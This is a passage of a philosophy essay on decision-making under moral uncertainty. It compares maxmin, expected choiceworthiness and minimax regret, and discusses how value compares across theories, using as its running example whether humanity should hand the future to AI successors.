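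The interpretation of the credal set also affects which decision rule results. On one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's readings, the set contains the distributions that are actually possible. A basic moral theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its probability can only be 1 or 0. The worst distribution for an option therefore gives probability 1 to the theory least favourable to it, and maxmin over credences becomes maxmin over theories.

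That reading gives an absurd result for the bet on pi. The only possible probabilities that the digit is 7 are also 1 and 0, so a maxmin chooser would refuse to pay even a cent for the bet, or for the same bet on any other digit. The set therefore has to represent what the chooser's evidence supports. It can still be wide, but a chooser who has thought about ethics at all has reason to make it narrower than the full range from 0 to 1.

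### Rawls's conditions

Thin evidence alone does not justify worst-case reasoning. People do not usually assume that an unfamiliar restaurant will make them sick. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave three conditions under which he thought it reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is best, a rule he called maximin. The conditions are that the choosers have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, that they care very little about gains above the minimum the rule secures, and that the other options have possible outcomes they could hardly accept.

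The handover only partly meets the condition about probabilities. A chooser may have no basis for an exact credence in the complexity theory, but few people would find every figure from 0 to 1 equally defensible. The example also assumes a lot about the successors, since S1 has a probability of exactly 0.2 throughout the credal set. People in this position might want a rule based on sets of probabilities, because maximin would ignore some of what they know and expected value would require exact probabilities they don't have.

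The condition about gains is far from met. On the consciousness, preference and complexity theories, a handover that goes well is worth three times as much as the human-run future, and advocates would put the ratio far higher. Rawls's choosers were securing basic liberties and a decent income for themselves, and they plausibly would not risk these for extra wealth. Someone who felt the same about their own life, and did not care whether there are galaxies full of happy successors, would hold a different theory of value from the ones in the table, on which three times as much of a good thing is three times as good. The minimum is not really secure either, because wars or dictatorships could ruin the human-run future.

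A handover that led to S2 would be a very clear example of an unacceptable outcome, because according to the consciousness theory it would replace humanity with nobody at all, and nobody could undo it. Keeping humans in charge also has possible outcomes that are hard to accept, such as the permanent mistreatment of conscious digital minds. When every option has an intolerable worst case, the condition about unacceptable outcomes gives no reason to prefer one to another.

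Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, defends maximin on different grounds. He considers choices in which neither option seems better than the other, but they don't seem equally good either, as when a diner chooses between carpaccio and cannoli. Moon thinks there is sometimes no fact about which is better, and sometimes a fact that the chooser cannot find out. He treats these as decisions under ignorance, where the chooser has no probabilities to work with. For such cases he rejects both expected value and the principle of insufficient reason, which would assign equal probabilities to possibilities the chooser cannot distinguish. He concludes that a rational chooser should pick the option whose lowest possible value is highest.

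This is close to the position of someone who thinks that experience and knowledge both matter, and that one is worth a definite amount of the other, but cannot tell how much. It requires neither a special dread of bad outcomes nor indifference to gains, so it could succeed even when Rawls's conditions are not met.

When maximin is applied to the handover, though, its verdict can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose unconscious successors would produce 30 units of knowledge and no experience, a human-run future would produce 10 units of experience, and a unit of experience is worth between 1 and 5 units of knowledge. Measured in knowledge, the handover is worth 30 and the human-run future between 10 and 50, so maximin favours handing over. Measured in experience, the human-run future is worth 10 and the handover between 6 and 30, so maximin favours keeping humans in charge, even though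 the options are the same. Expected value has a similar fault. If 1 and 5 are equally likely, the options tie when measured in knowledge, but when measured in experience the handover is worth 18 and the human-run future 10.

### Whether unknown odds are a burden

Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve give a moral reason for disliking ambiguity. On their egalitarian theory, facing unknown odds is a burden that makes a person's prospects worse. Suppose Ann will go blind without treatment. One treatment has a known 50 per cent chance of curing her, and a new one will either cure her or do nothing, with unknown odds. On their view, a doctor who cares about Ann should choose the first, because the second would also burden her with ambiguity. Similar reasoning might count against a handover to AI, for the sake of everyone it would affect.

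Jabarian objects with a two-stage version of Ellsberg's experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. A player draws a ball, puts it back, draws again and wins if the two colours match. Two draws from the known urn match with probability one half. If a proportion p of the balls in the unknown urn are red, two draws from it match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is one half if p is 0.5 and more otherwise (0.82 at p = 0.9, for instance), so the unknown urn is at least as good whatever it contains. A player who counts ambiguity against each draw will still choose the known urn both times.

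The draws stand for doses of medicine, so a doctor who avoids unknown odds at each step could give a patient a worse chance of recovery with no benefit in return. This is a good objection to treating ambiguity as bad in itself. It is a weaker objection to maxmin, because a maxmin player who evaluates the whole plan sees that the lowest chance is one half for both urns and is indifferent between them. Indifference is still a slight mistake, but a tie-break in favour of options that are never worse and sometimes better would correct it.

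Jabarian also asks why a doctor should impose caution on a patient who does not mind unknown odds. Pettigrew's climber, by contrast, gave extra weight to the most cautious members of her party. This disagreement matters less for theories of value than for medicine, because a consciousness theorist objects that S2 would be worthless, and would still object if unknown odds bothered them less.

### Coin flips and compromises

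A cautious rule for moral theories ought to favour options that are acceptable on every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give an example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* where such a rule seems to do this. A chooser has two equally credible theories and two equally likely states. The pairs below give each act's score on theory 1 and then on theory 2.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Expected value, theory 1 | Expected value, theory 2 | Lowest |
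|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| b | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. Maxmin across theories favours a, because b leaves theory 2 with only 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were examining a rule borrowed from bargaining theory, which multiplies together each theory's gain raised to the power of the chooser's credence in it. With gains measured from zero, their formula gives a product of 1.5 for a and about 1.41 for b, so this rule also favours a. (The paper prints 0.58 and 0.5, which do not follow from the formula, but the order is the same.)

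Act a seems safer than b only because the state determines which theory does better. In each state, one theory still gets 2 and the other gets 1, as with b, so a is fair in the way that a lottery is fair.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this point with James, who has a fixed sum to give away and is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more. Many people in his position would want to split the money. The bargaining rule allows this, but it equally allows James to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winner, because on each theory the two options have the same expected value. People who like to split their donations would not usually be content with the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the rule does not capture what attracts people to compromise, and they tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness.

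The objection also applies to maxmin when people first calculate each plan's expected value under each theory. Suppose engineers know how to build rich civilisations that feel nothing and conscious civilisations that never vary. They could give half the universe to each kind, or toss a coin and give all of it to one. If value increases in proportion to size, either plan has an expected value of 15 on both the consciousness theory and the complexity theory, so maxmin ranks them equally. But the coin toss guarantees that the universe will be worthless according to one of the theories.

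The column method, which takes the lowest score in each state, would rule out the coin toss by valuing it at 0 and the divided universe at 15. But that method can also reject a handover that every theory favours. The chooser therefore has to give up either the distinction between a compromise and a coin toss or the principle that an option all the theories favour is the better one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a possible defence of the coin, which is that if many donors toss coins, their donations as a whole will be split anyway. This defence does not apply to a handover, because a handover happens only once.

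### Choosing differently after learning more

In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) presents a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* summarises the argument as the claim that people cannot plausibly take moral and factual uncertainty into account at the same time. The problem arises for people who are unsure how risk-averse morality requires them to be.

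An invented version of the handover illustrates this kind of conflict. Suppose that S2 and S3 are equally likely, S1 is impossible, and the human-run future scores 14 on both the consciousness theory and the complexity theory. The chooser has a credence of one half in each theory. If they learned that S2 held, the handover would be worth 0 on the consciousness theory and 30 on the complexity theory, an average of 15. If they learned that S3 held, the scores would be reversed and the average would again be 15, so they would hand over in either case.

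Now suppose the chooser does not know the state, and their version of the consciousness theory is risk-averse. It averages the square roots of the possible scores and squares the result, so an even chance of 30 or 0 is worth 7.5 on that theory. The complexity theory is risk-neutral, so the handover is worth 15 on it. The average of the two is 11.25, so the chooser keeps the human-run future, although they would hand over if they knew the state, whichever it was.

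This violates the common principle that an option is better overall if it is better in every possible state. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that Nissan-Rozen's argument also relies on a dominance principle, which people who are unsure how risk-averse to be should not find plausible. Rejecting that principle is consistent, because a gamble can be objectionable under a risk-averse theory even if neither of its results is. They can also reply that expected choiceworthiness causes no such conflict if every theory is risk-neutral.

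Maxmin over credences can cause a reversal even when both theories are neutral about risk. Suppose the human-run future is again worth 10, and the credence in the consciousness theory can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. While the state is unknown, the handover is worth 15 on both theories, so the chooser hands over. If they learn that S2 holds, the worst case is a credence of 0.7 in the consciousness theory, which makes the handover worth 0.3 × 30 = 9. If they learn that S3 holds, the worst case is a credence of 0.3, and the handover is again worth 9. They refuse after either discovery because 9 is less than 10.

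Such a chooser would turn down a free and perfectly reliable report on whether the successors were conscious, because reading it would lead them to choose a future worth 10 instead of one they value at 15. They could promise in advance to ignore the report, but keeping that promise would mean breaking their own rule once the report arrived. This is a serious fault in a rule whose main appeal is prudence. It is worst when the decision is irreversible, because people should be especially keen to investigate such decisions first.

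Nissan-Rozen argues that moral hedging fails because it assumes that values can be meaningfully compared between theories. If they can't, the averages of 15 and 11.25 are meaningless, because each combines scores from two unrelated scales. Maxmin over theories has the same problem, since it can reject the handover only if a 0 on the consciousness theory is worse than a 10 on the complexity theory.

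## Comparing value across theories

We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a 0 on one theory is worse than a 10 on another. A theory's scores represent how it ranks options, including gambles between them, and many different sets of numbers can represent the same ranking, just as 10 degrees Celsius and 50 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

On the consciousness theory, a handover scores 30 if the successors are conscious and 0 if they are not, while the human-run future scores 10. The human-run future is therefore as good as a handover with a one-in-three chance of conscious successors. Multiplying every score by 3 and adding 7 gives 97, 7 and 37, and the two options are still equally good, since 7 + 1/3 × 90 = 37. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a ranking of gambles satisfies their axioms and the scores u represent it, then the scores k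 × u + c represent it equally well for any positive k and any c, so only the ratios between differences in score stay fixed.

The lack of a common scale does no harm while people reason within one theory. But without one, they can't identify "the lowest score on any theory", just as they couldn't find the coldest of four rooms if each had a thermometer with an unknown scale.

### Units and levels

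MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call two theories unit-comparable if it makes sense to say that the difference in value between two options on one theory is, for example, twice the difference between two options on the other. They call the theories level-comparable if it makes sense to say that an option's value on one theory is higher than, lower than or equal to an option's value on the other.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) and later papers, the economist Amartya Sen sorted rules for combining people's welfare by the comparisons they require. Adding up welfare, as utilitarians do, requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, but not knowing which of them is better off. Rawls's rule requires knowing who is worst off, but not how much anyone would gain. The same distinction applies to moral theories. Expected choiceworthiness is a weighted sum, so it requires units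 that are comparable across theories, while maxmin over theories requires comparable levels.

In the example, the handover at the midpoint distribution is worth 18 on the consciousness theory, 30 on the preference theory, 18 on the complexity theory and 0 on the human-centred theory. The human-run future is worth 10 on all four. The table changes only the human-centred scores, in ways that preserve that theory's ranking of every gamble. The averages use a credence of one quarter in each theory.

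| Human-centred scores (human-run future, handover) | Lowest, human-run future | Lowest, handover | Average, human-run future | Average, handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0, as in the example | 10 | 0 | 10 | 16.5 |
| 60 and 50, after adding 50 | 10 | 18 | 22.5 | 29 |
| 100 and 0, after multiplying by 10 | 10 | 0 | 32.5 | 16.5 |

On the original scores, maxmin favors the human-run future. Adding 50 to one theory's scores makes it favor handing over, as would adding any amount above 10. The addition doesn't change the ranking under expected choiceworthiness, because it raises both averages by 12.5. The multiplication does reverse that ranking, as would any multiplier above 3.6.

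The multiplication leaves maxmin's verdict unchanged only because ten times zero is zero. If the human-centred scores were 22 for the human-run future and 12 for handover, maxmin would favour handover, by 12 to 10. Halving those scores to 11 and 6 would reverse the verdict. Maxmin's verdict never changes when every theory's scores are transformed in the same way and higher scores stay higher. Taking the cube root of every score in the example therefore doesn't affect it, but expected choiceworthiness would switch to favouring the human-run future, by 2.15 to 2.09.

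Most writers on moral uncertainty want to average over theories, so they look for a way to compare units of value across them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explicitly leave aside comparisons of levels. Maxmin over theories needs those comparisons, so a proposal can do everything its inventor wanted and still leave maxmin meaningless.

### Equal ranges and equal variance

In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that, in each decision, people should count each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad. He compared this to giving each voter one vote, however strongly they feel. The method sets both the units and the levels for comparing value across theories.

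When the only options are a handover and a human-run future, one is best and the other worst on each theory. The handover scores 1 on the first three theories and 0 on the human-centred theory, and the human-run future scores the reverse. Both have a lowest score of 0, so maxmin ranks them equally. The same tie would arise for any two options that some theories rank one way and others the opposite way. Expected choiceworthiness favours the option that is best on theories with more than half of the total credence.

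Now suppose that people could also leave an empty universe. None of the four theories ranks this above either of the other options, but adding it widens the range that the scales cover. On the preference theory, for example, the scores of 0, 10 and 30 become 0, 1/3 and 1. The human-run future's lowest score is now 1/3 and the handover's is still 0, so adding the empty universe breaks the tie between them.

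Giving theories equal ranges is also only one way to treat them evenly. Sen criticised the corresponding rule for people by pointing out that one could just as fairly set everyone's worst option at 0 and make their scores add up to 1. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to give every theory the same variance, which measures how widely its scores spread around their average. They argue that this gives each theory "equal say". A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a decision, and variance measures how far a theory is from that.

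Equal variance fixes only the units of a theory's scores, since adding 50 to all of them does not change their spread. Maxmin also compares levels across theories, so applying it would require giving the theories the same average. Equalizing the averages does not change how options rank by expected choiceworthiness, but it settles how levels compare. The argument that theories should have equal say does not support this extra step.

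The table applies each method to the example. In the equal-variance row, the theories also have the same average. The last column shows the credence in the human-centred theory above which expected choiceworthiness favours the human-run future, if the other three theories share the remaining credence equally.

| Method | Maxmin over theories | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The example's own scores | Keep a human-run future | 55% |
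| Equal ranges, two options | Tie | 50% |
| Equal ranges, with the empty universe | Keep a human-run future | 34% |
| Equal variance, with the empty universe | Keep a human-run future | 37% |
| Scores adding up to 1, with the empty universe | Keep a human-run future | 26% |

With two options, equal variance gives the same result as equal ranges, as Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, points out.

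MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's main objection to equal ranges is that it favours theories that sort everything into two classes. They imagine someone with 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism that has upper and lower limits on value, and 1 per cent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Under equal ranges, a single lie becomes as bad as the worst possible outcome under that utilitarianism, so the person may not lie even to a murderer at the door. The human-centred theory also sorts everything into two classes, since it distinguishes only whether humanity continues. It has slightly more influence under equal ranges than under equal variance, though the gap is small with only three options.

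One repair is to compare theories over all possible options rather than only the available ones. But a consciousness theorist who adds up experiences can always imagine a larger happy civilisation, so there is no best option to set at 1. The variance method can handle some such theories if people attach weights to the possible options, but Gustafsson objects that nothing justifies the weights except that the method needs them. If people use only the available options, adding or removing an irrelevant one will sometimes change how the others are ranked. Sen showed that a rule that makes no comparisons between people cannot escape Arrow's impossibility theorem, even when everyone's welfare has exact scores. Such a rule must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions, one of which is that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third.

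MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend equal variance as a fair procedure for incomparable theories, not as a description of how theories really compare.

### Shared content

Another approach relies on the content of the theories. Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 that if two theories agree on the difference in value between some pair of options, that difference can serve as a common unit. Sepielli once proposed testing for such agreement by checking whether the theories give the same ratios of value differences among three options, but this test gives contradictory answers. Utilitarianism adds up years of good life, while one version of prioritarianism adds up the square root of each person's years, so that years count for more in short lives. Both agree that saving two sixteen-year-olds, who would each live nine more years, is twice as good as saving one. Saving one is worth 9 on the utilitarian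 scale and 5 − 4 = 1 on the prioritarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. For two people aged 64 who would also each live nine more years, the same test makes one prioritarian unit equal about 16.5 utilitarian units. Sepielli later gave up the test.

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that comparisons should rest on the content of the theories, including the deeper claims that explain the scores they assign. If two theories value beauty for the same reasons, beauty normally has the same weight in both, whatever else each values. This works well for theories that differ in one respect. For example, someone who is sure about humans but unsure whether animals count can hold the value of a human life fixed and ask what animals would add.

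The consciousness, preference, complexity and human-centred theories each value a single, different thing. Taken by themselves, they have no shared content, so this method doesn't fix units or levels for them.

A mixed theory that values two things can provide a way to compare theories that each value only one of them. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment, or both matter, but has no doubt about how to weigh the two if both do. It seems reasonable for him to use the same weights to compare the theory that values only pleasure with the one that values only accomplishment.

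The same can be done with humanity's continuation. Suppose someone takes seriously a view that values both experience and humanity's continuation, and asks how much extra experience would make up for the loss of humanity. If the answer is 10 units, the example's human-centred scores are right. If it is 100 units, the scores after the tenfold multiplication are right, and expected choiceworthiness favours keeping a human-run future. This seems the most useful way to think about the human-centred theory's unit, because it turns a question about scales into an ordinary, though very hard, moral question.

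The question of how value compares across two theories doesn't always have an answer. Beth, another character in the book, is sure that if pleasure and accomplishment both mattered, neither could be weighed against the other. So she has no reason to think that a theory valuing only pleasure can be compared with one valuing only accomplishment. Mixed theories can also conflict. One might equate a unit of pleasure with a unit of knowledge, another a unit of knowledge with a unit of beauty, and a third a unit of beauty with two units of pleasure. Someone who holds the value of each good fixed across all three will conclude that one unit of pleasure is worth two. Tarsney replies that a person who weighs goods differently on different theories needs some belief that explains the difference. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that this assumes the value of pleasure is the same across theories unless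 something changes it, which a sceptic denies.

Even when shared content makes two theories comparable, it lets us compare only their units of value, not their levels. Abel's exchange rate shows how much accomplishment offsets a loss of pleasure. To compare levels, he would also have to assume that a world with no pleasure is exactly as good on one theory as a world with no accomplishment is on the other.

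### One universal scale

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's own explanation uses an analogy with mass. On one view, objects have mass only in relation to each other, so doubling the mass of everything would change nothing. On the opposing view, each object has its own amount of mass, so doubling it would make a different universe. They think value works in the second way, with each option having its own amount of value and moral theories being rival claims about how much.

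If so, two theories can rank every gamble identically and still be different. The book's example is Sophie, who used to think that her friends and family mattered more than strangers and now thinks that everyone matters equally. She may have concluded that her relationships were never special, in which case her friends matter less than she thought. Or she may have concluded that she should treat everyone as family, in which case strangers matter more. Her rankings are the same either way, but everything is worth more on the second view. Similarly, a convert to the human-centred theory may have concluded that humanity matters far more than they supposed, or merely that nothing else matters.

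Such a scale would give meaning to units and presumably to levels as well, since each option has a definite amount of value. People would still have to work out where each theory sits on it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say they should do this as they settle other moral questions, by judging cases and changing their earlier beliefs no more than the arguments require. Gustafsson objects that the arguments for a moral theory never favour one size over another. For example, an argument for utilitarianism equally supports a version in which everything matters twice as much. He says that if there is no reason to divide credence among the versions in one way rather than another, the arbitrariness has only moved to how credence is divided.

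The objection has some force in the example. If someone splits their one-quarter credence in the human-centred theory equally between the version that gives the human-run future 10 and the version that gives it 100, the average for the human-run future is 21.25, against 16.5 for the handover. The larger version determines the ranking, though the person considers it no more likely than the smaller one.

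Maxmin has a worse problem here because it ignores credences. If every multiple of the consciousness theory counts as a separate theory, the human-run future can score 1, a thousandth, or as close to 0 as anyone likes, depending on the version. The human-run future's advantage over the handover then vanishes. If people also allow versions with different levels, there is no lowest score. A maxmin chooser would have to exclude nearly all of these versions completely, and it is hard to see what argument could justify that.

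### Starting from the judgement

Stefan Riedener reverses the order and derives comparisons between theories from judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty. If a person's overall judgements satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and rank one option above another whenever it is at least as good on every theory and better on some, then they fit an expected-value calculation with particular exchange rates between the theories. The argument is adapted from Harsanyi. On this constructivist view, the exchange rates are just the ones that fit the person's judgements.

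Suppose the first three theories share a scale, on which the handover is better by 8, 20 and 8, a total of 36. If someone with equal credences in the four theories judges that people should keep the human-run future, that judgement implies that the human-run future is better by at least 36 on the human-centred theory, rather than by 10 as in the example.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this gets the explanation backwards. Kate, for example, has 80 per cent credence in common-sense views about money and 20 per cent in Singer's view that she must give much of it to the very poor. It seems right for her to donate, but only because so much more is at stake if Singer is right. Gustafsson adds that many sets of judgements satisfy the axioms, and choosing among them looks as arbitrary as choosing exchange rates did.

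Riedener's approach helps maxmin even less. It produces only units, because adding a constant to a theory's scores never changes which option has the higher average. It also requires judgements that a maxmin chooser does not make. For example, if two handovers both score 0 on the human-centred theory, and one is much better on the other three, maxmin ranks them equally.

Carr's proposal to spread credence over hypotheses about the option itself, and not over theories, might seem to avoid the problem. The option's expected value is then

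E(a) = the sum, over possible values λ, of the credence that a's true value is λ, times λ.

The chooser still has to supply the values, even though all the hypotheses concern one quantity and so seem to need no conversion. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that her method can be put into practice but does not remove the need to justify comparisons of value across theories. The old question about units comes up in the example, where someone must decide how much worse the handover is if humanity's continuation is what matters, compared with how much better it is if experience is what matters.

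Levels are even harder to compare. Carr defines the possible values of options relative to one another, so the natural procedure is to choose a baseline and measure from it. Measured from the human-run future, the handover is worth +8, +20, +8 or −10. Its lowest value is −10 and the baseline is always 0, so maxmin favours the human-run future. Measured from the handover, the human-run future is worth −8, −20, −8 or +10. Its lowest value is −20, so maxmin favours the handover. Expected choiceworthiness favours the handover by 6.5 in both cases.

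This will happen with any two options on which the theories disagree. Whichever option is the baseline has the same score on every theory, and the other option scores lower on at least one.

### A shared zero and a shared unit

The example gives the human-run future the same score on every theory, so that future could be a baseline of this kind. The scores avoid the charge only if there is an independent reason for them. The reason offered is that every theory puts the empty universe at zero and the human-run future one common unit above it, which the example sets at 10.

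The zero is the more defensible of the two. *Moral Uncertainty* gives a similar-looking example, which compares a utilitarian theory that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures. An empty world is worth 0 on both theories, and a world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both. Adding 800 animals leaves the value at 100 on the first theory and raises it to 500 on the second. The consciousness, preference and complexity theories, at least in their simple forms, can all treat an empty universe as neutral because it contains nothing they count as good or bad. If "neutral" means the same on each of them, they share a zero level.

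The human-centred theory fits less well. Its adherents might regard humanity's end as a terrible loss, not a neutral state, and would then put the empty universe well below zero. The debit view would put the empty universe above the human-run future, as would any view on which the pain in human lives outweighs everything else.

If the theories share a zero, maxmin does not need a shared unit here. The human-run future scores above zero on all four theories, and the handover scores exactly zero on the human-centred theory. Multiplying any theory's scores by a positive number changes neither fact, so maxmin still favours the human-run future. The verdict of expected choiceworthiness, by contrast, depends on the unit but not on the zero.

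The unit has much less support. Utilitarians who disagree about animals agree about why humans matter, so it is natural for them to hold the value of a human life fixed. The four theories here give different reasons for valuing a human-run future, and there is no evident reason why a consciousness theorist's estimate of its experiences should equal a complexity theorist's estimate of its discoveries. The scores also depend on which human-run future sets the unit. A future with twice as many people but no more variety would have double the consciousness score and the same complexity score. Using that future to set the unit would halve every other consciousness score, including those for the handover.

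The example's unit is therefore a convenience, while its zero is a substantive assumption that has some support. A chooser who trusts levels but not units has an alternative to maxmin. According to *Moral Uncertainty*, Tarsney and Ron Aboodi have argued that in such cases an acceptable rule must at least respect stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some. With equal credences, the human-run future is certain to reach 10 but cannot reach 18, while the handover has a three-in-four chance of reaching each level. Neither option dominates the other, so the condition permits either.

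### If the theories cannot be compared

Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that the judgements of different ethical theories are not comparable, and Gustafsson and Olle Torpman took the same position in 2014. Gustafsson compares the problem to converting money without an exchange rate. Converting pounds to yen doesn't require a world currency, but someone has to set a rate, and moral theories usually come without one.

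Sceptics also object that once people set a rate, one theory can dominate the calculation. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total utilitarians favour it, and average utilitarians oppose it. If a unit of total happiness equals a unit of average happiness, expected choiceworthiness supports the policy unless the chooser is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in average utilitarianism. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a theory should have more influence when more is at stake on it. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they could not reasonably have dismissed this possibility just because it would dominate the calculation.

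They also point out that people often compare moral views. It makes sense to say that if animals have rights as humans do, killing them is a much more serious wrong than if they do not. This is a good reply to someone who thinks no two theories are ever comparable. It is less helpful for the handover, because the clearest cases involve views that differ in only one respect, while the four theories of value disagree about everything that matters. A moderate sceptic could accept the ordinary comparisons and still doubt comparisons among the four theories.

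Gustafsson and Torpman's alternative was My Favourite Theory, the rule that people should follow the theory in which they have most credence. Gustafsson has since rejected it. He imagines someone who is evenly divided between two theories and expects a new argument to raise their credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. They will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, they will take the first option whichever theory the argument favours. Whichever theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory. Always taking the second option is worth 4 on each, so the person has followed a plan that is worse on both theories, and the calculation doesn't compare value across them. Gustafsson shows that equal ranges and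 equal variance fail in the same way if they consider only the available options, and he gives a more complicated case in which the stakes do not depend on which argument turns up.

He concludes that expected choiceworthiness with arbitrary exchange rates might still be the best rule, provided people never change the rates. Fixed levels would not protect maxmin over theories in the same way. Like maxmin over credences, maxmin over theories can lead people to choose a handover before they learn whether S2 or S3 holds and refuse it afterwards, whichever holds.

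If the sceptics are right, a cautious chooser can rely only on judgements that need no conversion between theories, such as that one option is worse than another on every theory. All four theories rank the empty universe below the human-run future, so people should not choose the empty universe while a human-run future is available. If the human-centred theory is excluded, the other three all favour the handover at the midpoint, so no change of units or levels can affect the choice.

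When all four theories are included, they disagree about the handover, and a rule that uses only their rankings doesn't help much. One such rule chooses the option whose worst rank on any theory is highest, but with only two options, each is last on some theory, so they tie. Adding the empty universe as a third option would favour the human-run future, which is never ranked last. A sceptic should not accept even this rule, because it treats last place as equally bad on every theory.

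Maxmin over facts does not require comparing value across theories. Someone who gives up such comparisons and follows only the consciousness theory can still use maxmin to be cautious about poor evidence on machine consciousness.

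## Whether the most restrictive theory decides

Suppose research established for certain that S1 was true, with its conscious successors and rich world. On the consciousness, preference and complexity theories, the handover would be worth 30, against 10 for a human-run future. Someone might be almost sure that one of these three theories is right, but allow a one-in-a-million chance that the human-centred theory is, on which the handover is worth 0. Maxmin over theories ranks each option by its lowest score, so it favours keeping the human-run future. The handover's expected choiceworthiness is 29.99997.

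The objection to maxmin over theories is that it forbids every handover if even one theory counts every handover as worthless. Anyone not completely certain that this human-centred theory is false would have to act as if it were true, whatever they learned about the AI successors.

That describes the example fairly but is misleading about the rule, because the theory that determines maxmin's verdict need not be the most restrictive one or the one friendliest to humans.

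### Three meanings of "demanding"

People often object that the most demanding theory wins. This can mean at least three things, and each picks out a different theory in the example.

A demanding moral theory is usually one that requires large sacrifices. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, describe someone who can save five strangers from a runaway trolley only by putting their own legs in its path. According to common-sense morality, they may do this but don't have to. According to a more demanding view, it would be seriously wrong to refuse. A duty to make way for better successors would be extremely demanding, since it would require a whole species to give up its future. The human-centred theory requires no such sacrifice.

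Theories that require sacrifice can dominate a decision under expected choiceworthiness. If common-sense morality ranks the two options in the trolley case exactly equal, any credence in the demanding view makes losing the legs the only appropriate choice. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find this implausible for someone confident that they have a real choice. Likewise, replacement would be the only appropriate choice for someone who thought humanity was free to choose either future but gave a small credence to a duty to be replaced.

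"Demanding" can also mean assigning the lowest score, and this is what matters to maxmin over theories. The human-centred theory determines the verdict because it puts the handover at 0, below anything that another theory assigns to either option. (As with every verdict of this rule, that depends on where each theory's zero lies.)

The most demanding theory might instead be the one with the most at stake, meaning the widest gap between the options. When S1 is certain, the gap is 20 on the consciousness, preference and complexity theories and 10 on the human-centred theory. So the human-centred theory, which determines the choice under maxmin, is the one on which that choice matters least.

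### A different theory for every rule

If we add a suffering-focused theory to the list, on which suffering makes an outcome worse and nothing makes an outcome better, it might score the human-run future at −20, because people and farm animals would go on suffering in large numbers, and the handover at −5, because the successors' designers could remove most causes of suffering. These would be the lowest scores for each option, so maxmin over theories would favour the handover, even for someone who gives the suffering-focused theory a credence of one in a million. If people could also choose an empty universe, which scores 0 on all five theories, maxmin would rank it above both.

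Suppose a high-stakes theory replaces the suffering-focused one and values the handover at 1,000,000 and the human-run future at 10. Under maxmin over theories, people should still keep the human-run future, because its lowest score is still 10 and the handover's is still 0. That choice gives up 999,990 units on the high-stakes theory, but the rule doesn't take into account how much better one option is than another on the same theory.

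Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one available on each theory, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Keeping the human-run future falls short by 999,990 on the high-stakes theory. Handing over falls short by at most 10, on the human-centred theory, so minimax regret selects the handover. The result holds however small the credence in the high-stakes theory, because the rule doesn't use credences. Adding a constant to one theory's scores leaves every shortfall the same, so minimax regret avoids the dispute about zero points, but it still needs units that are comparable across theories.

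Expected choiceworthiness takes account of credences, but they make very little difference here. On this approach, someone should hand over if their credence in the high-stakes theory is above 1 in 100,000, even if they put all their remaining credence in the human-centred theory.

The table shows the verdicts when S1 is certain, for someone with credence 0.8 in the human-centred theory and 0.2 divided among the consciousness, preference and complexity theories. An added theory gets a credence of 0.01, and the other credences shrink in proportion. The figures in brackets are for the human-run future and then the handover. For minimax regret, they are the largest shortfalls, so lower is better.

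| Theories considered | Maxmin over theories | Minimax regret | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | Keep (10, 0) | Hand over (20, 10) | Keep (10, 6) |
| With the suffering-focused theory | Hand over (−20, −5) | Hand over (20, 10) | Keep (9.7, 5.9) |
| With the high-stakes theory | Keep (10, 0) | Hand over (999,990, 10) | Hand over (10, 10,006) |

A credence of one per cent reverses the verdict of maxmin in one case and of expected choiceworthiness in another. Minimax regret favours the handover throughout, even though this person thinks the human-centred theory is four times as likely as the other three original theories combined. On the original list, the human-centred theory would determine the verdict of minimax regret only if its gap between the options were more than 20.

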